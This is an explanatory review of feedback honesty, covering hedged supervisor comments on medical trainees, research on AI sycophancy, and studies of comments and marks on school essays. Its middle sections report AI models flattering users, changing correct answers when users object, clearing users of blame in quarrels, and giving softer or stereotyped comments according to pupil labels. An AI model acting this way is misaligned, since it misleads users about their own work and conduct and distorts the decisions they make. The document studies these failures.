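In general, a comment can be credible only if the supervisor has nothing to gain by lying about either kind of trainee. When both readers see the same comment, the supervisor's gains or losses from deceiving each of them are added together. So if private comments to each reader would be credible, a shared comment can be too. But a shared comment can also be credible when one or both of the private comments would not be.

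A shared comment can be trustworthy even when neither reader could trust a private one. A stern supervisor might gain 2 by telling an adequate trainee that they are poor, because the trainee then works harder, but lose 4 if the board believed it. As before, calling a poor trainee adequate gains the supervisor 3 if the board believes it and loses 5 if the trainee does. In private comments, this supervisor would tell the board that poor trainees are adequate and tell adequate trainees that they are poor. In a shared comment, either lie brings a net loss of 2.

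When a comment isn't credible, the board must rely on what it knows about trainees in general. Suppose one in twenty is poor, and the board values letting an adequate trainee progress at 1 and stopping a poor one at 9. Letting everyone through is worth 0.95 per trainee on average, and stopping everyone is worth 0.45. The board therefore lets everyone through, including the poor trainees, even though it knows the comments are uninformative.

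In the model, both readers know the supervisor's incentives, the supervisor has no reputation to protect, and nobody can reward honesty with a side payment. There are only two kinds of trainee and two choices for each reader. Even where the payoffs make honesty an equilibrium, there is another in which the supervisor writes something meaningless and the readers ignore it. Farrell and Gibbons think the honest outcome is more likely when both readers, if told nothing, would act as though the same thing were true. That holds here if the trainee, like the board, would assume that all is well.

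Reputation probably matters more in a real hospital than in the model, because a board may read the same supervisor's comments for years. But in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such a game in the laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed communication with the first.

Coded language undermines the discipline a shared comment can provide, which depends on both readers taking the same meaning from the same words. If the board reads "good" as "poor" and the trainee reads it as "good", the supervisor has in effect sent two private messages on one form. The neurologists who criticised students aloud and praised them in writing did the same with two separate channels. In the example, a supervisor who gains 3 and loses 5 would most like to send each reader a different message, so the board shouldn't take the written praise at face value.

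### What a language model does with a hedge

Some hospitals now use language models to help boards get through the comments. *From Data to Dialogue* (2026), a conference presentation on training in emergency medicine, describes a model that drafts the board's letter to each trainee from written evaluations, other records and notes from the board's discussion. Board members edit every letter, and trainees learn that AI helped to write it. The board saved substantial time, and trainees found the letters clearer and more personal. These improvements are useful, but they don't show whether the model interpreted the comments correctly, because a model that took "good" literally could produce the same benefits.

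A trainee's file might contain three comments: "Good resident, solid knowledge base", "Met expectations" and "During my two weeks with her, she seemed a little slow to start the clinic". A literal summary would give the board positive feedback and a minor concern about speed, and the board would miss two possible warnings. A summary without the hedges would present one supervisor's tentative impression that she is slow as a fact. A summary that decoded the comments would describe her as probably below average, which might be right, but might be unfair if the first supervisor calls everyone "good".

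Partin, Dambro and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's ratings of family medicine residents with those of their competency committee. A model could do well on such a comparison without understanding the code, by relying on scores elsewhere in the file. A 2021 study of 24 surgical residents by Abbott and colleagues, summarised in *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, gives an idea of how much the comments and scores overlap. The researchers used software to predict a committee's ratings and measured its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language analysis alone scored 0.83, other data alone 0.84, and both together 0.87.

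A better test would use comments that experienced doctors have already ranked, as in *Cracking the code*. One group of doctors would rank the residents from the original comments and another from the model's summaries. The summaries would have lost part of the message if these two rankings agreed much less than rankings from two groups who both read the originals. The hospital could also add "during my two weeks with her" to some comments and check whether the summaries keep that qualification. Until a model passes both tests, it would be safer for the board to see the supervisor's exact words beside the summary, with any decoding marked as the model's interpretation.

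Decoding the comments could help the trainee too. If the board's letter says plainly that several supervisors were worried about her knowledge, she may learn for the first time what they meant by "good". Supervisors who had counted on her not finding out might then choose even vaguer words.

AI can also turn spoken feedback into a written record. In a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, some of the 13 instructors at a workshop for first-year students used software that transcribed their conversations and drafted feedback notes for them to edit. The neurologists gave aloud the criticism that they left off the form, and Canadian residents turned to spoken feedback to avoid the paperwork. The trial's notes were for learning, but if a hospital stored such notes and let a board read them, supervisors would have a reason to hedge their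 spoken feedback too.

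## When a chatbot judges the user's own work or conduct

Hospital supervisors soften their comments partly because they have to face the trainee again. A chatbot doesn't have to, but companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. This is one likely source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with its user beyond what the evidence supports. Sycophancy is hard to catch when users ask about their own work or conduct, because usually nobody else reads the answer.

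### The same text with and without an author

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They gave each assistant the text alone, then the same text with an added sentence in which the user said they had written it, hadn't written it, liked it or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. If the added sentence made no difference, the new comment should be more positive about half the time.

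The assistants were often more positive when the user said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. But a comment can be more positive without changing the verdict. "Nice work, but the third step is wrong" is warmer than "The third step is wrong", but both point out the same mistake. This experiment therefore can't show whether the assistants were being more tactful or more lenient.

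Two other tests in the paper used questions with right answers, where changing a response to suit the user is harder to excuse. In one, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In the other, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions when the user doubted its answers.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that human preferences were part of the cause. Companies commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict these choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The researchers took 15,000 such pairs, had GPT-4 describe them in terms of 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

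Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people would prefer. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. The people making the comparisons therefore had only a slight bias towards agreement, but training can amplify it. Selecting answers more aggressively with the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

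The cause of sycophancy is still in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of three training pipelines and argues against blaming the preference data.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update about a week later because it flattered users. According to The Verge, OpenAI said it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users are often rating the model's assessment of their own essay or idea, so training on those ratings can reward the model for pleasing them, whether or not the assessment is accurate.

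OpenAI had some warning. In a later statement quoted by Techyes, it said its qualitative assessments had been "hinting at something important". Its automated tests were not broad enough to catch the problem, and its user trials did not measure it in enough detail. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch.

*SpecEval* (2025) points out that the update also broke OpenAI's own rules. These are published in its Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the Spec, models have been expected since February 2025 to give constructive feedback when users ask for a critique. The model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder reported. It should also give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question. Joanne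 Jang of OpenAI said users should not have to "carefully engineer their prompt" to stop the model agreeing with them, according to Techyes.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe several revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and none mentions withdrawing this guidance. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to feedback because a user who asks "How do I make this brilliant essay even better?" assumes that the essay is brilliant, and the model may have to correct that assumption.

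The Spec's position is close to having a model make one judgement and report it differently to each reader. It allows kind wording but not a verdict that depends on who is asking. Models may not comply, as the 2025 update showed.

### Praise where there is no answer key

Newer models still praise too much, though how much depends heavily on the subject. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave models short contributions from invented users, including answers to maths and economics questions and moral reasoning. They scored how strongly each response praised the user, subtracted the praise the contribution deserved, and counted any surplus as excess.

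The deserved amount depends on V, the quality of the contribution, and E, the ability one would expect of that person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It rises with the difference V − E, along an S-shaped curve that levels off. A correct sum has V = 1. If E is 0.2 for a five-year-old and 0.95 for an engineer, the child has exceeded expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by 0.05, so "Great job!" suits the child better. (The values of E here are only illustrative.)

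By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 per cent of its responses on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3 per cent in economics and 0.3 per cent in chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 per cent on moral reasoning and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7 per cent. The models most often exaggerated how insightful a contribution was. When an invented therapist gave a shallow reason for thinking that being a physician is moral, Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer".

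The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When the researchers judged a sample of Claude's responses, they found excessive praise in 29.6 per cent of those on moral reasoning and 3.8 per cent of those on economics, a ratio of about 8, compared with about 32 on the automatic measure. People also disagree about what counts as excessive. Two experienced American schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other, and somewhat less with the researchers.

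One explanation for the contrast is that an economics question in the test had a right answer, so praising a wrong one would be an obvious mistake, while moral arguments and admissions essays have no set answer to compare them with. If that explanation is right, models flatter most where users have the fewest other ways to check their work.

The amount of praise also carries little information. Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they deserved. The top group deserved nearly 200 times as much as the bottom group, but GPT-5.4 gave it only about four times as much. A student learns little from such a model's compliments, much as an employee learns little from a rating of 4 when nearly everyone at the company gets a 4.

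Asking a chatbot for its opinion makes excessive praise more common. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same contributions, GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise rose from 7.1 to 15.2 per cent and Claude's from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent.

These results don't mean that sycophancy is growing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, with one message from a user leaning each way. The messages asked for advice on a choice, though, and feedback on an essay might have followed a different trend.

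### Whether the judgement changes or only the report

Suppose a student thinks the answer to a chemistry question is B, and a model that would otherwise have answered C also answers B. The model may now rate B as more likely to be correct, or it may still rate C higher and answer B only because the student wants to hear it.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to tell these apart by changing who would see the answer. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a user's mistaken belief about the answer. In one version, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and in the other, that only an independent grader would see it. The mistaken belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both versions.

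This suggests that the user's belief affects the judgement, and that the model is not just being polite to the user. Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Models were swayed even more by claims from apparently reliable sources, such as experts. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user does have some special influence. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier research that also found more sycophancy for first-person claims than for third-person ones.

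The result may not extend to feedback on essays. Both versions of the prompt told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which may have removed any reason to please the user. A multiple-choice answer also leaves no room for a warm tone or deliberate omissions.

These recent comparisons all vary who holds a belief, whereas Sharma and colleagues varied who wrote a text. A modern version of their test could present the same essay as the user's own, as a classmate's, and with no author named, and ask each time for a score and the most serious weakness. It would be leniency if the model gave the essay a higher score or no longer mentioned the weakness when the essay was the user's own, and tact if only the wording changed.

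### Both sides of one quarrel

Feedback on conduct is harder to test than feedback on an essay, because the model sees only the user's account. Researchers have used the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the writer. On average the models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of cases, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The forum's verdict was that people should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the writer and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

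ELEPHANT, a set of tests by Cheng and colleagues, builds on the idea of face, the public self-image that hospital supervisors also protect when they hedge. On open-ended personal questions, the models used indirect language in 87 per cent of replies, compared with 20 per cent for people. The models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies, and people did so in 22 per cent.

The forum's verdict is an unreliable standard, since a popular comment can be wrong and the forum's readers may be harsher than most people. ELEPHANT's two-sides test depends on it less. The model judges whether the narrator is to blame in two versions of the quarrel, one told by the original writer and one by the other person. A model that blames neither narrator seems to be siding with whoever is asking.

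Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on 1,000 pairs of stories. They used four models, each through both its consumer app and its developer interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own software. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the API and 43.0 per cent in the app. ChatGPT cleared both narrators more often in the app, by 24.2 percentage points.

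Using posts whose writers the forum had blamed, Klem and Peters measured three other behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's description of the situation. The table combines all four.

| Model | Sycophantic responses, developer interface | Sycophantic responses, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
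| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

This could affect people who never mention in their prompt who will read the feedback. A student will probably paste an essay into the app, while a university may assess it with software that uses the developer interface. If the pattern for quarrels also holds for essays, the student would usually get the kinder answer. Both would believe they were using the same model, and neither would have any way of noticing the difference.

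The cause of the gap is unclear. Apps often add hidden instructions, such as to be warm, and these may raise sycophancy in the three American models. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That explanation seems weak because the same company supplies both the app and the developer interface, so it would have to account for why the emphasis appeared only in the app.

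Several features of the test make clearing both narrators look worse than it is. Models had to answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole" without explaining, although the forum also has labels for quarrels in which everyone or nobody is at fault. In one pair that Klem and Peters print, a 15-year-old asks about getting angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about having gone out. A sensible person might think the anger was understandable and the night out was fine, and could clear both without contradiction because the two narrators are asking about different acts.

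The rewriting can also change the evidence. In the teenager's version the mother leaves "to get drinks at a sports bar", and in hers she goes out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Real people on opposite sides of a quarrel also describe events in their own favor and leave out whatever hurts their case. An assessor that believes each narrator will reach different verdicts even if it applies the same standard, because it has been given different facts. But it should not sound certain after hearing only one side.

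A model might also be lenient towards everyone. One that answered "Not the Asshole" at random 91 per cent of the time would clear both narrators in about 83 per cent of pairs (0.91 × 0.91), close to DeepSeek's figure, without favouring the user. Adding a bystander's account would help to rule this out. If the model clears the mother when she asks but blames her when a neighbour tells the same story, it is favouring its user, whereas if it clears her both times, it is lenient whoever asks.

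None of these problems explains the gap between DeepSeek's two figures, 82.3 and 43.0 per cent, because Klem and Peters used the same stories and the same instruction in both places. The gap is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

### Where tact ends

A user's claim to have written a text is almost no evidence of its quality when the model can read the text. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an essay is too weak for the university in question, which is odds of four to one. The claim of authorship would bring this down to even odds only if people were four times as likely to make it about a strong essay as about a weak one. There is no reason to expect that, because people who write weak essays also say they wrote them.

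A user's account of their own conduct is different because it may be the only evidence there is. The mother knows whether she left money for food, so the model should give her account some weight. But she also has an interest in the verdict, so the model should make its answer conditional. It could say that she did little wrong if she left money and said when she would be back, but that her son might describe the evening differently.

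A chatbot has good reason to give more advice and use gentler wording when the user wrote the work. It might tell the student who wrote about the bicycle workshop, "The opening works well. The ending repeats it, which is the main thing holding the essay back, so I'd start revising there." It could tell a teacher who asked about the same essay, "The opening is good, but the ending repeats it, and that's the essay's main problem." Both readers learn what is wrong and how much it matters.

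Praise becomes flattery when it changes what the reader would conclude. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give a test that also works outside their experiment, which is to delete the flattering sentence and see whether the recommendation or main message changes. Deleting "The opening works well" from the advice to the student doesn't change the message. But if the reply begins "This is ready to send" and mentions the ending among some minor edits, deleting the first sentence changes the message. Pulipaka and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it buries its main objection this way, even though the objection is there.

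They also show that reducing sycophancy can make a model cold. A simulated user had a five-exchange conversation with each of eight recent models, often pressing for a favourable answer. An automated judge scored the conversations separately for sycophancy and for failing to acknowledge the user's feelings and circumstances accurately. The researchers then repeated the conversations with an instruction to put accuracy first. They also gave some models a balanced instruction, which asked for firm conclusions and proportionate warmth.

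| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or inaccurate about the user | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or inaccurate about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The balanced instruction removed more than half of the sycophancy in both models without making them colder, so most of the flattery wasn't necessary for kindness. The accuracy instruction still produced less sycophancy, so some conflict between kindness and accuracy remained. The researchers wrote the balanced instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well on conversations they didn't design.

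Counting every softened criticism as sycophancy would obscure this distinction. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent for indirect language probably includes a lot of ordinary politeness, and Klem and Peters accept that validation and indirectness can be appropriate. Clearing the user of blame is more serious because it is a verdict the user may act on.

### Whether encouragement is worth some inaccuracy

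A defender of flattery might say that persistence matters more than accuracy. Beginners usually produce weak work, and many would improve if they kept going. If a frank verdict makes a student give up, a kind exaggeration may do more good. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite supporting studies in which praise increased motivation and persistence, though they also cite research linking excessive praise to lower resilience after failure.

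*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised their writing after feedback from chatbots with different personas. Those with an objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, while those with a mildly sycophantic one added about 7. If flattery made people work harder, we would expect the opposite. But the final drafts did not detectably differ in quality.

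Neither finding is strong evidence. Added words are a poor measure of effort, since a good revision may cut text. Quality improved by only around 0.3 points on a five-point scale under every persona, so a difference between personas would have been hard to detect. The argument from persistence is about whether people are still writing a year later, which a single round of revision can't show.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence for the milder defence of flattery, that it makes criticism easier to accept, among 1,500 people who made decisions with or without a chatbot's help. People also found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

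Conlon and Schwardmann's main finding is more reassuring about flattery. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using the ordinary chatbot, even though it gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted the reverse. One explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, as experienced doctors do when they read "good resident". People who rarely used AI converged less, which fits this explanation, since they would have had less practice at discounting.

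Even if most users discount a chatbot's praise, it misleads those who don't know to, just as the hospital code misleads people who can't read it. Discounting also makes honest praise less useful, since a student who has written an excellent essay will discount that compliment too.

Most of the benefits of encouragement are available without a false verdict. The model can tell a beginner that the second draft is clearer than the first, pick one weakness to work on instead of listing nine, and point out that the weakness is common and fixable. It can praise a child for work that would be unremarkable from an adult, as long as nobody will read the praise as a comparison with adults. (A model that guesses how much to expect from a pupil's name or background creates a different problem.)

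The case for exaggerated praise is weakest when the user has a decision to make. A student who asks whether an essay is good enough to submit tonight is asking about their own work, but will also use the answer to decide whether to submit it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job to write novels is in the same position. Both could themselves lose a great deal by believing an exaggerated compliment.

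### Judging first and rewording second

Assessing the work before wording the feedback is one way to keep kindness from affecting the judgement. The model first assesses the essay using a prompt that doesn't mention who wrote it or who likes it, and records a score, the main weakness, a recommendation and a confidence level. In a separate request, a model then words this record for the student, changing the tone but not the content. The version for an admissions officer starts from the same record.

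In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) did something similar with translations. Seven models scored translations out of 100 and commented on them. Another model then rewrote the comments to be more positive, neutral or negative, more or less structured, and shorter or longer. It was told to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. The model that wrote the original translation then revised it using one version of the comments.

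The rewording mostly preserved the judgement. Other models checked a sample of 84 rewrites and found that 81 kept the original issue and 81 kept the recommendation. On a stricter check, 70 passed, so about one in six had changed in some way that might matter. Negative rewrites passed least often, at 7 of 12, compared with 63 of 72 for the other kinds. In one case, a comment that gave a translation 95 out of 100 with a small reservation about style became an unfavourable review.

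Severity and supporting detail were the first things to change. Feedback for a student is more likely to err by softening "the ending is the main problem" into "you could also look at the ending". A developer could check for this by showing the reworded feedback, without the original record, to a new reader and asking them to guess the score and name the main weakness. If the recorded score is 5 out of 10 and readers of the gentle version guess 7, the wording is too soft. This check needs human readers at least some of the time, because the translation study tested how models respond to feedback, and feedback to models doesn't need softening to spare their feelings.

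Hiding the author works less well when the model is judging conduct. A developer could rewrite a quarrel as one between A and B, and tell the model which of them is the user only after it has given its judgement. That would remove the direct pull towards siding with the user. It would not supply the facts the user left out, so the record would still need a note that it rests on one side's account.

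The harder problem comes after the first reply, when users argue. In Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited occurred after the model's first answer. A fixed record helps because the model can compare each new message with the grounds for its original judgement. The score should not change because a student writes, "I worked really hard on this", but the model should drop its suspicion that a claim was made up if the student produces police figures showing that bicycle theft in the town halved.

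Simply making a model stubborn would not achieve this. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet. The suggestion was right on half of the questions. The first result alone makes Opus look like the better judge, so a developer who tests a feedback tool only by having users complain about their scores might choose one that also ignores the police figures.

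## AI comments and marks on school essays

Schools have decades of evidence on whether people do better work after getting feedback, which chatbot research rarely examines. This matters because even accurate criticism does not help a pupil who ignores it. Unlike most chatbot users, pupils often get a mark along with the comments, and the mark may count towards a qualification.

### What pupils do with comments and marks

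The best-known experiment on comments and marks used puzzles. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, studied 132 Israeli pupils aged about 12, all from the top or bottom quarter of their class. In three sessions, they built words from sets of letters and did a second task that called for original ideas. After each of the first two sessions, some classes got a one-sentence comment, such as "maybe it is possible to think of more long words". Some got a mark between 40 and 99 showing how they compared with their classmates, and some got both. Before the last session, the experimenters said they would not evaluate the new puzzles.

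These were the average scores on the word puzzle:

| Feedback | Strong pupils, first session | Strong pupils, last session | Weak pupils, first session | Weak pupils, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Mark | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Both | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Pupils improved after comments and got worse after marks. Those who got both did worst on this puzzle. They had the same advice as the pupils who improved, but few of them used it. Among pupils advised to find more long words, 92 per cent of those who got only a comment did so, compared with 35 per cent of those who also got a mark. When the experimenters asked pupils to recall their feedback, 95 per cent of the comment-only group remembered at least part of the comment. Most of the group that got both remembered the mark, but 45 per cent remembered any of the comment.

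Butler's explanation is that a comparative mark shifts a pupil's attention from the puzzle to how they compare with others. The strong pupils' scores fit this explanation. Those who got marks did as well on the word puzzle as those who got comments while they still expected another mark, and their scores fell only once no more marks were coming.

Butler's experiment is weaker support for a comments-only rule on essays than its fame suggests. Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, observes that people who tell teachers to give "No grades, comments only!" typically cite this one study. It lasted three days and involved no essays. Butler also assigned whole classes, four to each kind of feedback, so one restless class could account for part of any difference between the groups.

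Later research supports the preference for comments over marks, but not the claim that marks always do harm. *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from primary and secondary schools. Pupils who got comments achieved more and were better motivated than pupils who got grades. But pupils who got grades achieved more than those who got no feedback, though their motivation was lower.

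It is less settled whether a comment loses its value when it comes with a mark. An article in Kappan, an American education magazine, describes a 1958 study by Ellis Page in which students who got a comment with their grade later scored higher than those who got only the grade. The article says later studies confirmed this, citing a 1976 review by Stewart and White, but Krampen (1987) reports that the review looked at 12 attempts to repeat Page's result and found little agreement with it. Ohio State University describes a more recent study of a high-stakes test, in which grades with written comments motivated students more than no feedback did. A school that has to give a mark therefore has no good reason to leave out comments, but it can't assume that pupils will use them.

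Feedback of any kind can lower performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covers 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would put the average person who got feedback ahead of about two-thirds of those who didn't. But more than a third of the effects were negative, and chance variation between samples could not explain this. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi noted that it made no difference on average whether the feedback reported success or failure. They theorise that feedback helps less the more it shifts attention from the task to the self, which is close to Butler's explanation.

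*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found a similar average effect, 0.48, in 435 education studies, with a smaller share of negative effects, 17 per cent. Rewards and punishments, which carry little information, had an average effect of 0.24, while feedback that helped learners understand their mistakes, why they had made them and how to avoid them had an average effect of 0.99. The larger figure comes from only 42 effects, and journal articles reported bigger effects than dissertations did, so it is probably too high. Even so, the direction of the difference agrees with Butler's results and suggests that an AI should comment on the essay rather than praise the pupil.

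Honest criticism does not have to discourage people. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) found across 78 studies that negative feedback did not reduce people's interest in a task compared with neutral feedback or none. Praise might still motivate them more than criticism, but this result weakens the case for hiding faults to protect a pupil's interest.

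### Comments for the pupil, a mark for the examiner

Suppose a pupil writes to the head teacher arguing that community service should be compulsory, but the third paragraph undermines the first. A pupil who gets 14 out of 25 learns that the letter is mediocre but not what to change. A comment such as "You say in your third paragraph that forced volunteers do bad work. How does that fit with your opening?" gives the pupil something to do next. If Butler is right, adding the mark to the comment makes the pupil less likely to act on it.

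An examiner with several thousand letters from pupils in different schools needs consistent marks, because even excellent comments will not show which of two pupils wrote the better letter. The examiner has to compare pupils, even though such comparison may distract a learner.

A teacher can serve both purposes by giving the comments first and the mark only after the pupil has revised. This withholds part of the judgement, but it isn't misleading if pupils know that a mark is coming and the comments make clear how serious the problems are. A pupil whose letter would fail must be able to tell that from the comments, because they have no other sign of it until the mark arrives.

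AI comments seem to work reasonably well for teaching. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found no statistically significant difference in performance between learners given AI feedback and those given human feedback. The estimated difference was 0.25 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.11 to 0.60, so a sizeable difference is still possible. Results varied widely among the studies of language and writing.

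AI comments can help only if students read them. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, followed 1,899 university students who wrote essays in English as a foreign language and could open automated comments on their grammar. Half the students never opened them, and students looked at comments on only about one draft in seven. The website showed an automated score for every draft but put the comments on a separate screen. That layout may have encouraged students to look only at the score, as Butler would predict, but the study had no comparison group without scores.

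They also asked experienced teachers to rate a sample of the comments, but the ratings did not significantly predict whether students liked a comment. Only a small minority of students clicked "like" or "dislike", so the data are limited. The few who explained a dislike said the comment was wrong or had highlighted the wrong words, and none said it was too harsh.

### Comments that stay cheerful

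The tone of a teacher's comment partly indicates how good an answer is, as a mark does. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared teachers' comments with those of three AI models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Teachers and models also marked each answer out of 10. The researchers measured tone with software that counts positive and negative words and gives a score from −1 to 1.

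The teachers' tone rose with the mark, from −0.07 for answers that scored 0 to 2 up to 0.45 for those that scored 8 to 10. The models' comments on the weakest answers scored between 0.17 and 0.26, below the models' overall averages of 0.37 to 0.40, so their tone also varied somewhat. But even these comments were more positive than the average teacher comment, which scored 0.14.

The content of the comments on these weakest answers differed as well:

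| Comments on answers the teacher marked 0 to 2 | Teachers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Include praise | 23% | 47–57% |
| Point out a misconception | 32% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3% | 60–77% |

The models did not do worse than the teachers on every measure. Teachers almost never told the weakest students how to improve, perhaps because they were marking finished assessments. But telling a student to add more detail does not help if the student has misunderstood the idea. The researchers sorted the comments by looking for phrases such as "confus" and "incorrect", so they will have missed comments that corrected misconceptions in other words. Some of the positive tone may also come from words like "improve" and "clarity", which sound positive even in a suggestion.

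The models' marks correlated at about 0.8 with the teachers', so the models could tell weak answers from strong ones. The problem is mainly in how they report their assessment, since a low mark can come with a cheerful comment. Unlike flattery of a user who says "I wrote this", these cheerful comments also appeared when the models saw only a question, a model answer and the student's reply. A school that hides marks so that pupils will read the comments would remove the more informative half of such a report.

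The AI could keep a warm tone and still tell pupils how much each problem matters, in words they understand, such as "this is the main reason the argument doesn't work yet" or "a small point to fix at the end". Then pupils wouldn't have to work out from the adjectives how bad the essay is.

### The same essay from different pupils

Tone can also depend on who the AI thinks wrote the essay. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-grade pupils and asked for comments that would help the writer revise. They repeated the request with one extra sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". The essays stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the comments came from the added sentence.

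For each label, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most clearly set the resulting comments apart. They then measured what share of the comments these words made up, leaving aside very common words and words about the essay topic. The figures with a label in this table add their estimated effect to the share without one:

| Label | Some of the 20 words | Share without a label | Share with the label |
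|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | "spelling", "vocabulary", "correct" | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | "great", "easier", "simpler" | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | "powerful", "perspective", "systemic" | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Female | "love", "empathy", "wonderful" | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | "let's", "great", "interesting" | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The models used "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often when the label was "Black" instead of "White", and "argument", "reasoning" and "vague" less often when the label mentioned a learning disability. Tan and colleagues conclude that pupils with several of these labels got more praise and less substantive criticism. For English language learners, the feedback shifted mostly towards correcting grammar and away from commenting on ideas.

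Some of the comments were stereotyped. One model wrote that community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Another wrote that a pupil presented as Asian should write "I" with a capital letter "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

Some increase in the percentages was guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues chose words that were more common with the label and then counted them in the same comments. The percentages also don't measure how many useful criticisms the comments contained. The research would be stronger if teachers who didn't know the labels had listed the faults that each set of comments identified. Still, the printed comments are consistent with the word lists, and the pattern was broadly similar in all four models.

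The request may have encouraged the models to use the labels, since it was for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and the label was the only information about the pupil. But companies advertise this kind of personalisation in their commercial tools, and a tool with access to school records could receive the same information without a teacher typing it. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels.

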